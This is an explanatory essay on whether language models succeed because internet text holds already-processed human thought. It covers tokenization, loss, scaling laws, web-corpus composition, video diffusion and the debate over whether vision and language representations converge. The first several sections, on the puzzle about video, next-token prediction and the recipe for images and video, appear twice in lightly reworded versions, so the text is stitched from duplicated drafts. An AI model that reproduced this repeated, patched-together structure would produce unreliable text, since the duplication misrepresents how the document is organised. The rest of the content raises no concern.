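# Internet text as processed human thought rather than raw data

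## What language models learn from, and the puzzle about video

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers build one by running it over an enormous collection of writing, most of it from public web pages, and adjusting its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. Models built this way answer questions, translate, write programs and work through mathematics problems, although nobody programmed those abilities individually. Researchers disagree about why predicting text should produce them. One explanation is that the text contains the results of human thought, because people had already picked things out of the world, named them, compared them and tried to explain them before anyone wrote a web page. It is hard to determine whether this accounts for the abilities, and the answer affects what to expect from models that learn from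 video, robots or scientific instruments.

Suppose a climber boils a kettle at 4,000 metres. A friend takes a photograph, and a thermometer in the water writes its reading to a file every second for ten minutes. Somewhere on the web is the sentence "water boils at a lower temperature at altitude". The photograph and the temperature log are raw data, which are recordings of the world made without a person deciding what each part means. Rawness is a matter of degree, since the friend did choose where to point the camera. A modality is a kind of data defined by its physical form, such as text, images, video, audio or robot actions. Modality doesn't determine whether data is raw. The temperature log is text because it consists of typed characters, but it is still raw data because nobody composed it.

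### Predicting the next token

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict parts of a huge dataset. If the data is text, a program first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on how large models train, puts the usual vocabulary at tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries. Its rule of thumb is that one token covers about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. By that rule, the kettle sentence, which has 46 characters, is eleven or twelve tokens long.

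The model reads the tokens up to some point and assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "water boils at a lower temperature at", a decent model might give "altitude" a probability of 0.3 and spread the rest over "high", "higher" and thousands of unlikely candidates. The loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.3 costs 1.2, and a probability of 0.001 costs 6.9. For a whole text the losses add up:

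L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

After each batch of text, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and the training program then adjusts all the parameters a little to lower the loss. This repeats over trillions of tokens. No person has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answer at every position. The formula for the loss contains nothing about kettles or air pressure, so if the model learns a fact about boiling, it does so because the fact helped it predict some page.

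A model's loss falls in a regular way with scale, and a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, amount of data and computation. A common form, from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues, is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers fit the constants to many training runs, then use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed computation budget between a larger model and more data. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the San Francisco company Essential AI trained models of 2.3 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens, which it described as eight times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. That puts the optimum near 20 tokens per parameter, not counting the parameters that store the vocabulary.

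### The same recipe for pictures and video

Images aren't made of words, so developers have to decide what counts as a token. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) shrank every image and video frame to 224 × 224 pixels and sampled video at one frame per second. In one set-up, each token was a patch of 14 × 14 pixels flattened into a list of colour values, which makes 256 patches per frame. By default, they instead used learned codes, which are lists of numbers that a separate, already trained network produces from each image, keeping some features and dropping others. They settled on SigLIP 2, a network that had been trained with language supervision. A model that seems to learn from images alone may therefore be influenced by human descriptions through its codes, which makes it harder to compare learning from text with learning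 from pixels.

The training task is again to predict something already in the data. Developers hide part of an image and have the model fill it in, or show it some frames and have it predict the next one. With a film of the kettle, they might show the model a still lid and have it produce the frame in which the lid starts to rattle.

A text model can list every possible next token and give each a probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of video. Steam can curl in endless ways, and a model that simply minimises its average error will predict the mean of them, a grey blur. Diffusion is the usual solution. Tong and colleagues used a version called flow matching. The training program takes the code of a clean image z₀ and some random noise ε, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes them as z_t = (1 − t)ε + t·z₀. The model receives the mixture, along with context such as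 earlier frames, and predicts z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the image. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in small steps (25 in this study). Starting from different noise produces a different, sharp image of the steam.

Once one model can take in both text and video, researchers can test for transfer, which is improvement on one task or kind of data that comes from training on another. Transfer also happens within text. In Essential AI's experiments, a model that spent the last 80 billion of its 400 billion training tokens on mathematical web pages solved 26.4% of a set of grade-school word problems, while an otherwise identical model that continued on general web text solved 4.8%. Tong and colleagues found that a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text plus silent, unlabelled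 video predicted ordinary web pages at least as well as one trained on the text alone.

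## What language models learn from, and the puzzle about video

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers build one by running it over an enormous collection of writing, mostly from public web pages, and adjusting its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. The resulting models answer questions, translate, write programs and work through mathematics problems, although nobody programmed those abilities individually. Researchers disagree about why predicting text produces them. One explanation is that the text reflects earlier human work. Before anyone wrote a web page, people had already picked things out of the world, named them, compared them and tried to explain them. Whether that work accounts for the models' abilities is hard to determine, and the answer affects what to expect from models that learn from video, robots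 or scientific instruments.

Suppose a climber boils a kettle at 4,000 metres. A friend takes a photograph, and a thermometer in the water writes its reading to a file every second for ten minutes. Somewhere on the web is the sentence "water boils at a lower temperature at altitude". The photograph and the temperature log are raw data, meaning recordings of the world in which no person has decided what each part means. Rawness is a matter of degree, since the friend chose where to point the camera. A modality is a kind of data defined by its physical form, such as text, images, video, audio or robot actions. Modality does not determine whether data is raw. The temperature log is text because it consists of characters, but nobody composed it.

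### Predicting the next token

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict parts of a huge dataset. For text, a program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on how large models train, puts the usual vocabulary at tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries. It also gives a rule of thumb that one token covers about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. The kettle sentence has 46 characters, so it would be about eleven or twelve tokens.

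The model reads the tokens up to some point and assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "water boils at a lower temperature at", a decent model might give "altitude" a probability of 0.3 and spread the rest over "high", "higher" and thousands of unlikely candidates. The loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.3 costs 1.2, and a probability of 0.001 costs 6.9. For a whole text the losses add up:

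L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

After each batch of text, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and the training program shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This repeats over trillions of tokens. No person has to label anything, because the page already contains the right answer at every position. The formula contains nothing about kettles or air pressure, so if the model learns a fact about boiling, it does so because the fact helped it predict some page.

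Loss falls with scale in a regular way. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, amount of data and computation. A common form, from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues, is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Researchers fit the constants to many training runs. The formula indicates how to divide a fixed computation budget between a larger model and more data. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI, a San Francisco company, trained models of 2.3 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens and described this as eight times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. That puts the optimum near 20 tokens per parameter, excluding the parameters that store the vocabulary.

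### The same recipe for pictures and video

Images have no word boundaries, so developers have to decide what counts as a token. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) converted every video frame to 224 × 224 pixels and sampled video at one frame per second. In one of their set-ups, each token is a patch of 14 × 14 pixels flattened into a list of colour values, which makes 256 patches per frame. By default, they instead used a separate, pretrained network to convert each image into learned codes, which are lists of numbers that keep some features and drop others. The network they chose, SigLIP 2, was trained with language supervision. A model that seems to learn from images alone may therefore get information from human descriptions through these codes, which complicates comparisons between text and pixels.

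The training task is again to predict something the data already contains. Developers hide part of an image and have the model fill it in, or show the model some video frames and have it predict the next one. With a film of the kettle, the model might see a still lid and have to produce the frame in which the lid starts to rattle.

The analogy with text is imperfect here because a text model can give a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame. Steam can curl in endless ways, and a model trained only to minimise the average squared error of its next frame will predict the mean of them all, a grey blur. Diffusion is the usual solution. In flow matching, the version that Tong and colleagues used, the training program takes the code of a clean image z₀ and some random noise ε, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes them as z_t = (1 − t)ε + t·z₀.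 The model receives the mixture, along with context such as earlier frames, and predicts z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the image. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in small steps, 25 in this study. Different starting noise produces a different sharp image of the steam.

Researchers can test for transfer between text and video once one model can take in both. Transfer is improvement on one task or kind of data that comes from training on another, and it also happens within text. In Essential AI's experiments, a model that trained on mathematical web pages for the last 80 billion of its 400 billion tokens solved 26.4% of a set of grade-school word problems. An otherwise identical model that stayed on general web text solved 4.8%. Tong and colleagues found that adding video without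 captions to 520 billion tokens of text left the model at least as good at predicting ordinary web pages.

### What a web corpus contains

Most pretraining text comes out of Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts it at more than 300 billion pages and several petabytes, probably over 100 trillion tokens. Developers throw most of it away. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, began with a sample of 1.64 trillion tokens and had 200 billion left after removing junk and duplicates, about an eighth. They then sorted the remainder into 24 formats with a small classifier that imitates the judgements of a large language model. (The two agreed on about 92% of the pages where the large model was confident.) They also measured how the mix shifts under FineWeb-Edu, a popular filter that keeps the pages with the highest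 scores for educational value. Some of the formats, in percent of the corpus:

| Format | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu filter |
|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Content listings (site maps, catalogues) | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Essays and other nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 |
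| Tutorials | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Structured data (tables, datasheets) | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Documentation and source code | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Knowledge articles, tutorials and academic writing, the formats most clearly meant to explain things, make up about 10% of the cleaned corpus. Product pages and spam make up nearly 14%. The 10% figure understates the amount of explanation, since blogs and comment sections are full of people arguing about why something happened, and a page that sells pressure cookers may well explain boiling points. Even so, the web is far from an encyclopedia. The filter raises the share of explanatory formats to about 32%, so developers do some of the selection in a modern training set, long after the text was written. Filters differ a good deal. In *FLUX* (2026), another filtered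 corpus, knowledge articles and tutorials each make up almost 15%, but product pages also make up 14%.

Text corpora already contain a little material that is close to raw, such as structured data. The climber's temperature log would be an example if the climber posted it.

Developers usually add code, mathematics and papers from other sources because the crawl contains little of them. Essential AI found mathematics in under 0.5% of it. The training mix in *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, is 76.1% web pages and 13.6% academic documents. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) puts the share of source code in that mix at about 7%. The proportions also vary by language. News is the largest genre in the South Slavic corpora of *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), and promotional text makes up 12–20% of the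 Slovenian, Croatian and Bulgarian corpora.

AI writes or edits a growing share of the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detectors over 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected statistically for the detectors' mistakes. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from near zero before 2022. The share ranges from 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites to 27.5% on the most obscure. The argument that internet text is processed human thought therefore depends on when the text was collected. The first broadly capable language models learned from a web written almost entirely by people, while a developer who crawls it today gets a mix of human and AI writing.

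### What is left to work out from a kettle

The kettle sentence is 46 characters long and takes up 46 bytes. Ten minutes of readings take up 8,400 bytes, at 14 bytes for a line such as "14:03:07,86.6". The photograph takes up about 150,000 bytes when shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, and about 36 million at the full resolution of a 12-megapixel phone before compression. Even the shrunken photograph is over 3,000 times the size of the sentence.

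Any claim that one modality offers "more data" than another needs a unit, because the ranking can change between bytes and tokens. The photograph is larger in bytes but becomes only 256 patches, while the log, at four bytes per token, becomes 2,100 tokens. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) contains the same reversal on a larger scale. For its reference robot, simple sensor readings make up about 1% of the uncompressed bytes but 45% or 76% of the tokens, depending on how the video is divided.

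The records also differ in what they leave to the learner:

- From the photograph, a learner must work out which coloured regions belong to one object, that the object is a kettle, that the plume comes from water hidden inside it, and that the bare ridge behind suggests height. The temperature leaves no readable trace in the picture. Neither does the comparison with sea level, so this photograph alone can't yield the rule, however long anyone studies it.
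- The log has the temperature to a tenth of a degree. The learner must find out that the second column is a temperature, that it belongs to water, and that the flat stretch near 87 °C marks boiling. Altitude appears nowhere in the file. With a second log from the coast, though, the size of the effect could be read straight off the numbers.
- The sentence already picks out the two quantities that matter and states how they are related, for water in general. It leaves open what the words refer to, how large the effect is (roughly one degree for every 300 metres), why it occurs, and whether the writer was right. Other sentences can fill in much of this. A film of the kettle would show how steam moves in far more detail than most writers would ever bother with.

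### The puzzle

Video is abundant. YouTube alone hosts the equivalent of 280,000 years of it, according to an estimate by the research firm Omdia in Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). At one megabit per second, a modest rate for compressed video, that is about 1,100 petabytes, hundreds of times the size of Common Crawl. At one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, it is about 2,300 trillion tokens, more than twenty times Common Crawl's likely minimum. These figures are rough, and much video is repetitive, as is much of the web. University researchers estimated that YouTube had 14.8 billion videos in mid-2024, as TechSpot reported. That is about half of Omdia's later figure, but halving the total would still leave YouTube much larger than Common Crawl.

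Yet text first produced general abilities, meaning that one model could handle many unrelated tasks. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) note in *Position* that text and video are both abundant online and can both be used to train models by prediction, but that language models had changed practical work while video generation had stayed largely within entertainment. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* calls human-like understanding the "most shocking result" of text prediction, given that the models never observed the world as people do. Video models have since improved, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates photorealistic virtual worlds in which other AI systems can practise. But Quartz still describes such work as a side bet, with the largest investments going to language models, so unequal effort may explain part of the gap.

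There are three competing explanations for the rest. The processed-text view is that models learn so much from text because people have already abstracted and explained the world in it. The equal-modality view is that text has no special status, and that models will learn as much from other data, given scale and a suitable training objective. The limits view is that text is processed thought, and that learning from it produces imitation or transmission rather than understanding or discovery.

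## The view that text works because people have already done the thinking

The processed-text view starts from the fact that people make language. Clouds exist whether or not anyone looks at them, but a sentence about a cloud exists only because someone thought about it. "Language doesn't exist in nature," the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said on a podcast, according to Briefly's *Top AI researchers say language is limiting*. Li wants AI to move past language, and added that people "build civilization beyond language". Holders of the processed-text view accept her premise but draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that language is such good training material because people made it.

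Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, applied this to the puzzle about video when the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised it in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025). Levine said that the idea of building intelligence by predicting video is even older than the idea of doing it with text. He asked Patel to imagine a camera pointing out of the window. A model that has to predict everything in the shot could get very good at predicting pedestrians, or it could learn to predict the ice particles in the clouds, and it would take a very long time to get from one to the other. He said text has "already been abstracted into those bits that we as humans care about".

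Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, look to the training data to explain what language models can do. The models are transformers, a type of network that also classifies images, so their architecture doesn't seem specific to language. They can't do pragmatic inference (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words) before training, and they pick it up while learning to predict text. Language has compact expressions for ideas that are otherwise hard to hold in mind, and many people developed those expressions over many generations. Lupyan and colleagues argue that a strong enough learner trained on them ends up with a compressed model of the world. The shared architecture is only suggestive evidence that the data makes the difference, since text and image models have also differed in size, training task and funding.

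### What writers do before a model reads them

The thinking people have already done includes at least four tasks, each of which saves the learner a different kind of work: selecting what matters, naming categories, stating causes and reasons, and labeling particular cases.

Whoever wrote the kettle sentence left out the colour of the lid, the wind and the brand of stove, and kept two quantities. A learner that starts from recordings has to find those two itself. If the recordings cover 1,000 quantities that vary from one mountain camp to the next, there are about 500,000 pairs to consider. If the learner accepts any pair with a correlation that chance would produce one time in a thousand, it will accept about 500 meaningless pairs along with the real one. Recordings from more camps would rule out the meaningless pairs, but a reader of the sentence can learn which two quantities are related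 without any recordings.

People overlook the work of naming because names seem obvious once they exist. "Boiling" covers a kettle, a pan of soup and a geyser, which look nothing alike, but excludes a glass of fizzy water, which looks rather like a boiling pan. Nobody can see altitude, and measuring it requires an agreed zero at sea level. A learner with only pictures would have to form these concepts itself, whereas text supplies them ready-made, spelled the same way nearly every time. Lupyan and colleagues describe a vocabulary as thousands of "pre-discovered abstractions" that are much easier to learn than to reinvent. Their best example is exact number. Hardly anyone could invent number words, but people learn them readily once they exist, and people who lack them struggle with exact quantities even in a society that counts. Lupyan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people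 learned categories more easily when the categories had names.

The kettle sentence only states a regularity, but plenty of other pages give the reason, which is that the air presses less hard on the water up there. This is difficult to learn from raw data. High camps are also cold and windy, so a learner with temperature logs from a hundred of them may be unable to tell whether the pressure, the cold or the wind matters. An experimenter can settle it by putting warm water in a jar at sea level and pumping out the air, and a reader who can't do the experiment can learn the result from someone who reports it. Lupyan and colleagues point out that language models learn causal links, which researchers had thought couldn't be learned from passive observation, let alone from passively observing language. This seems less mysterious if the passive observer is reading other people's conclusions. The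 drawback is that a model can learn a wrong reason as easily as a right one.

Internet text also contains labels that people have already supplied. Someone might caption a friend's photograph "water boiling at 87 °C, base camp, 4,000 m". On a cooking forum, a traveller in La Paz asks why the lentils are still hard after an hour of cooking, and somebody replies that it's the altitude. A label ties a particular case to a general category, and on the web it often comes just after a description of the case, as a diagnosis follows symptoms. A model trained to predict the next token therefore gets a lot of practice at predicting labels from descriptions. Pretraining needs no hired labellers partly because millions of people have already done some labelling in the ordinary course of writing. With raw video, developers would have to pay for labels or do without them.

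### Copying the writer or recovering the world

What a model learns from text is a separate question from what the text contains, and people often conflate two answers to it. In one version of the view, text records how minds work, and the model copies the thinking. In the other, text is a compressed description of the world, and the model recovers the world from it.

*Language Models in Plato's Cave* (Levine, 2025) proposes that language models got their abilities by observing human minds through text and copying what those minds do. Levine calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains", and the copy it produces is crude. He offers this account as an alternative to the inference that, because language models acquire many of the mind's abilities with a simple learning algorithm, the mind may learn by a similar one. Physicists reason in a similar way when they accept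 Hooke's law as the right theory of springs because it is simple and predicts well. In Levine's view, copying also explains the disappointing results from video. A video model has to learn about the physical world from observation, as people do, and that requires a learning algorithm as good as theirs. A language model can instead copy some of the results of people's learning.

If Levine is right, the success of text prediction is only weak evidence that prediction is a good way to learn about the world from scratch.

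Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of the other version in a public conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang in March 2023. *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model* (Miessler, 2026) includes a transcript. "This text is actually a projection of the world," Sutskever said, and to compress the text really well, a network has to learn some representation of the process that produced it.

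A model's total loss on a text, measured in bits, is the length of the file into which a program could compress that text using the model's predictions, so training for low loss is training for better compression. Suppose 1,000 travel pages each mention an altitude and then the boiling temperature of water there, to the nearest degree, somewhere between 70 and 100°C. Without a rule linking the two, a model needs about five bits for each temperature, or 5,000 bits in all. A model that has learned to subtract one degree from 100°C for every 300 metres of altitude needs almost none. Training therefore favours learning the rule, even if none of the 1,000 writers knew it.

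The Gradient traces the idea that language mirrors the structure of reality back to at least Plato, and notes that the idea's current supporters point to how different large models come to represent concepts in similar ways. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems if the models all trained on much the same web pages.

People understandably mix up the two versions, since the world and the writer together produced the text. Sutskever's list of what the network learns includes people's "hopes, dreams, and motivations". In an interview with Patel, he argued that good next-token prediction requires understanding the reality behind the token, and he counted the writers' thoughts and feelings as part of that reality. In a later one, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he described the data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". Lupyan and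 colleagues also fall somewhere between the two versions, because they think a model recovers "the world through human eyes".

*The Cave Allegory Revisited*, an online post about OpenAI's GPT models, has a useful picture of this. Plato imagined prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things on a wall. The post puts GPT in a deeper cave, where it can't see even the shadows and only hears the prisoners talking, and where it tries to predict what it will hear next. It could improve by learning how the prisoners think or by working out what casts the shadows. It probably does some of both. (Tong and colleagues, as The Decoder reports, use the same allegory as a complaint: text is a lossy compression of reality, and models should see the objects themselves.)

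The two views predict different results where no writer has done the thinking. Suppose every sentence that states or explains the link between altitude and boiling were deleted from a corpus, leaving recipes and travel diaries in which cooks in La Paz correctly report that lentils take a couple of hours there. If models recover the world, a model trained on the remaining text should work out that food takes longer to cook at higher altitudes. It should also estimate cooking times reasonably well for a mountain village that no page mentions, given the altitude. If models copy thinking, it should repeat the cooks' habits for each town and do badly on the village. This is hard to test with a real corpus because someone has nearly always explained the relevant link somewhere.

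Sutskever's and Levine's versions also differ on video. In Sutskever's version, text is valuable as a projection of the world. Video is another, far bulkier projection, so enough of it with enough computation ought to yield much of the same knowledge. Text would just require less data and computation, which brings this version quite close to the equal-modality view. In Levine's version, ten thousand hours of steam footage contain no thinking to copy, so adding more won't help much, though footage of people explaining what they are doing might. The most useful kinds of text should also differ, with worked solutions and arguments mattering most if models copy thinking, and wide factual coverage, including terse tables, doing well if they reconstruct the world.

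Patel asked Sutskever whether predicting text could ever do more than match people. Sutskever thought it could, because a good enough network might extrapolate from ordinary people to an imaginary person with far greater insight, and then predict what that person would do. This is hard to explain as pure copying, since there is no such person to copy. But Sutskever was arguing about what should be possible, and he offered no experiment to support it.

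### Most web pages explain very little

Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, wrote in June 2024 that the average web page is "so random and terrible" that it isn't clear how earlier language models learned anything at all. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the remark on his blog. If most of the text is junk, finished human thought seems an odd explanation for why models can learn from it. Explanatory formats also made up only about a tenth of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted.

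A tenth is still 20 billion tokens in their corpus, or about 15 billion words, roughly twice what a person could read in eighty years at sixteen hours a day. A page can also be processed by people without explaining anything. For example, a shop's page for a kettle lists its capacity, wattage and boiling time, which somebody has already selected and named.

That second reply is a bit too easy, because if we accept it, almost nothing anyone writes could count against the view. The other half of Karpathy's remark is more informative. He said that models learn "a lot better and faster" from educational content, partly because the average page contains irrelevant detail that interferes with training. If most of the value came from selection and naming, the average page would be decent training material. Apparently it isn't, which suggests that much of the value is in the explanations and worked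 cases. This favours the processed-text view only moderately, because educational pages are also cleaner and less repetitive, and they resemble the exam questions that researchers use to test models. Experiments with filtered and rewritten text can separate some of these causes.

### A child needs far fewer words

If text is so easy to learn from, it is strange that language models need so much of it. Lupyan and colleagues concede that the models are trained on orders of magnitude more language than any person encounters. A child in a talkative household might hear 20,000 words a day, or about 110 million by the age of fifteen. Essential AI trained its small experimental models on 400 billion tokens, or about 300 billion words, which is some 2,700 times as many. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the figure is nearly 70,000 times. Even if the child heard twice as many words, the small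 models' training text would still be more than a thousand times larger.

Sutskever told Patel that a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. Karpathy, in a 2025 interview with Patel, suggested that forgetting is part of the reason. People can't recite a random string after one or two passes over it, as a model can, so they have to look for patterns. A model's memory of its training documents may make general patterns harder for it to learn.

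I don't think this refutes the processed-text view, because it compares two learners and the view compares two kinds of data.

Children differ from language models in nearly every respect, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of learning from text. A child has an evolved brain, can ask questions, and spends the day handling the things that people are talking about. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) lists the quality of the input as a difference, as well as the quantity. Even at one glance per second and 256 tokens per glance, the rate that Tong and colleagues used for video, a child who is awake twelve hours a day takes in about 60 billion tokens of vision over fifteen years, compared with roughly 150 million tokens of speech. The comparison shows that today's models learn inefficiently from text, but not whether the same models would learn any better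 from something else.

So "unusually learnable" has to mean roughly that a given network, with a given amount of computation, gains more general ability from text than from other data. Lupyan and colleagues say that the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on nonlinguistic data, with the second group tested on nonlinguistic versions of the tasks. They predict that nonlinguistic data will be enough for the kinds of intelligence that other animals have, and will usually work better than language for these. They expect networks without language to struggle with analogies, with a sophisticated grasp of what others are thinking, and with learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival. A model trained only on uncaptioned video that was good at analogies would be a serious problem for their view.

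## The view that text is one kind of data among several

Supporters of the equal-modality view expect someone to build such a model eventually. They think text came first because it is compact and happens to suit next-token prediction.

### The same formula fits every kind of data

The oldest argument for this comes from scaling laws. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers at OpenAI on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems, and compared the results with earlier ones for language. One form of scaling law fitted everything:

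L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is the number of parameters or the amount of computation, and x₀ and α are constants that differ between kinds of data. L∞ is the loss that would remain at unlimited scale, which Henighan and colleagues interpret as the randomness of the data itself. The other term is what the model still has to learn. For model size, α was 0.07 for language, 0.13 for images of 32 × 32 pixels, 0.16 for mathematics and 0.24 for video. Ten times as many parameters would therefore remove 42% of the learnable loss for video and 15% of the loss for language. (The 15% applies to the whole loss, because they couldn't yet estimate L∞ for language.)

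So scale improves models of images as well as models of text. It also helps when the data has no human author, since a program generated the mathematics problems. A second regularity has held up less well. Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as roughly the 0.7 power of computation in every domain, but the Chinchilla study later put the exponent for language nearer 0.5. Vision also needs disproportionately more data than language, according to The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up*.

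Similar curves are weak evidence of similar usefulness, because the loss includes every predictable detail, whether or not anyone cares about it. At 8 × 8 pixels, billion-parameter models came within a few nats per image of L∞, which was about 600 (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). They modeled these images nearly perfectly, though hardly anyone could recognize an object such as a kettle in them. For 32 × 32 images, Henighan and colleagues found that seeing the picture improved a model's prediction of the caption by about 8 nats, equivalent to two to three words. The unpredictable detail in a picture of that size accounts for about 6,800 nats. Web captions often describe the picture only loosely, which lowers the 8-nat figure, but the gap is still enormous.

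Another result in the same paper gives the equal-modality view more support. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to name the objects in photographs, larger models did better, even at sizes where prediction loss had almost stopped falling. The models had learned something about objects from predicting pixels, though it was hard to tell how much from the loss curve.

### Whether vision and language models sort things alike

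*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, says in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* that vision and language models align because "they're both shadows of the same world". This is close to Sutskever's idea that text is a projection of the world, except that it gives text no special status.

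A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. The numbers in one network don't correspond to those in another, so researchers compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Suppose the climber has six captioned photographs, of a kettle, a saucepan, a teacup, a geyser, a glacier and a tent. A vision model processes the photographs and a language model processes the captions. In the vision model, the kettle's two nearest neighbours are the saucepan and the teacup, which have similar shapes. In the language model they are the saucepan and the geyser, because all three captions mention boiling. One neighbour out of two matches, so the kettle scores 0.5. The alignment between the models is the average of this score over all the items:

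alignment = average over i of |S_image(i) ∩ S_text(i)| / k

S(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of item i, and k is 2 here. Randomly chosen neighbours would score 0.4 on this example, since each item has only five candidates.

Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, so a chance score would be about 0.01. They compared many pairs of layers and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models, and the top score was 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether 0.16 indicates poor alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

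They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by telling things that occur together from things that don't. Under ideal conditions, the similarity such a network assigns to a and b approaches

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

plus a constant. If kettles and steam occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, K is log 8, or about 2.1. It would be 2.1 for photographs and for sentences alike, provided that every event has exactly one photograph and one sentence, and the reverse. Real data breaks this condition. The climber's photograph lacks the temperature, for example, and Huh and colleagues concede that no image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

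The most damaging test so far, in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), enlarged the collection of pictures to 15 million. In a small collection, two models may share a nearest neighbour only because nothing closer is available. In the larger one, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs that shared a modality stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. With enough pictures of cars, a vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make. Agreement held steady when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, staying at 1% of its size. So the models form similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

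*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks score higher on the usual similarity measures partly because of their size. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall layout, but agreement about near neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that this agreement falls to about 5% when the models' similarity values for those neighbours must also closely match.

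Researchers dispute whether better language models still align more closely with vision. Koepke and colleagues found that recent models don't follow the earlier trend on reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to Wikipedia's short, noisy captions. Using detailed captions that people wrote for the purpose, they found that alignment across 21 language models correlated with general knowledge (0.66) but not with skill at arithmetic word problems. Alignment scores between vision and language rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 within a modality. But they again used 1,024 pictures at a time, so this doesn't answer the objection about fine detail. An earlier study, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), also found shared structure and reported that it reflects human judgements.

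In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) went beyond comparing lists of neighbours by transferring a direction from one model to another. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's internal numbers that most increases its tendency to produce that word. Using 1,446 words, they fitted a single rotation that maps these directions from a text-only model to a model that also processes images. They rotated the text-only model's direction from "dog" to "elephant", two words left out of the fit, and added it to the second model's internal numbers as it processed a photograph of a dog. The second model then identified the animal as an elephant. The method also worked on image classifiers trained without text, but people had chosen their 1,000 categories and labelled their training images, so the classifiers had hardly learned from raw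 data.

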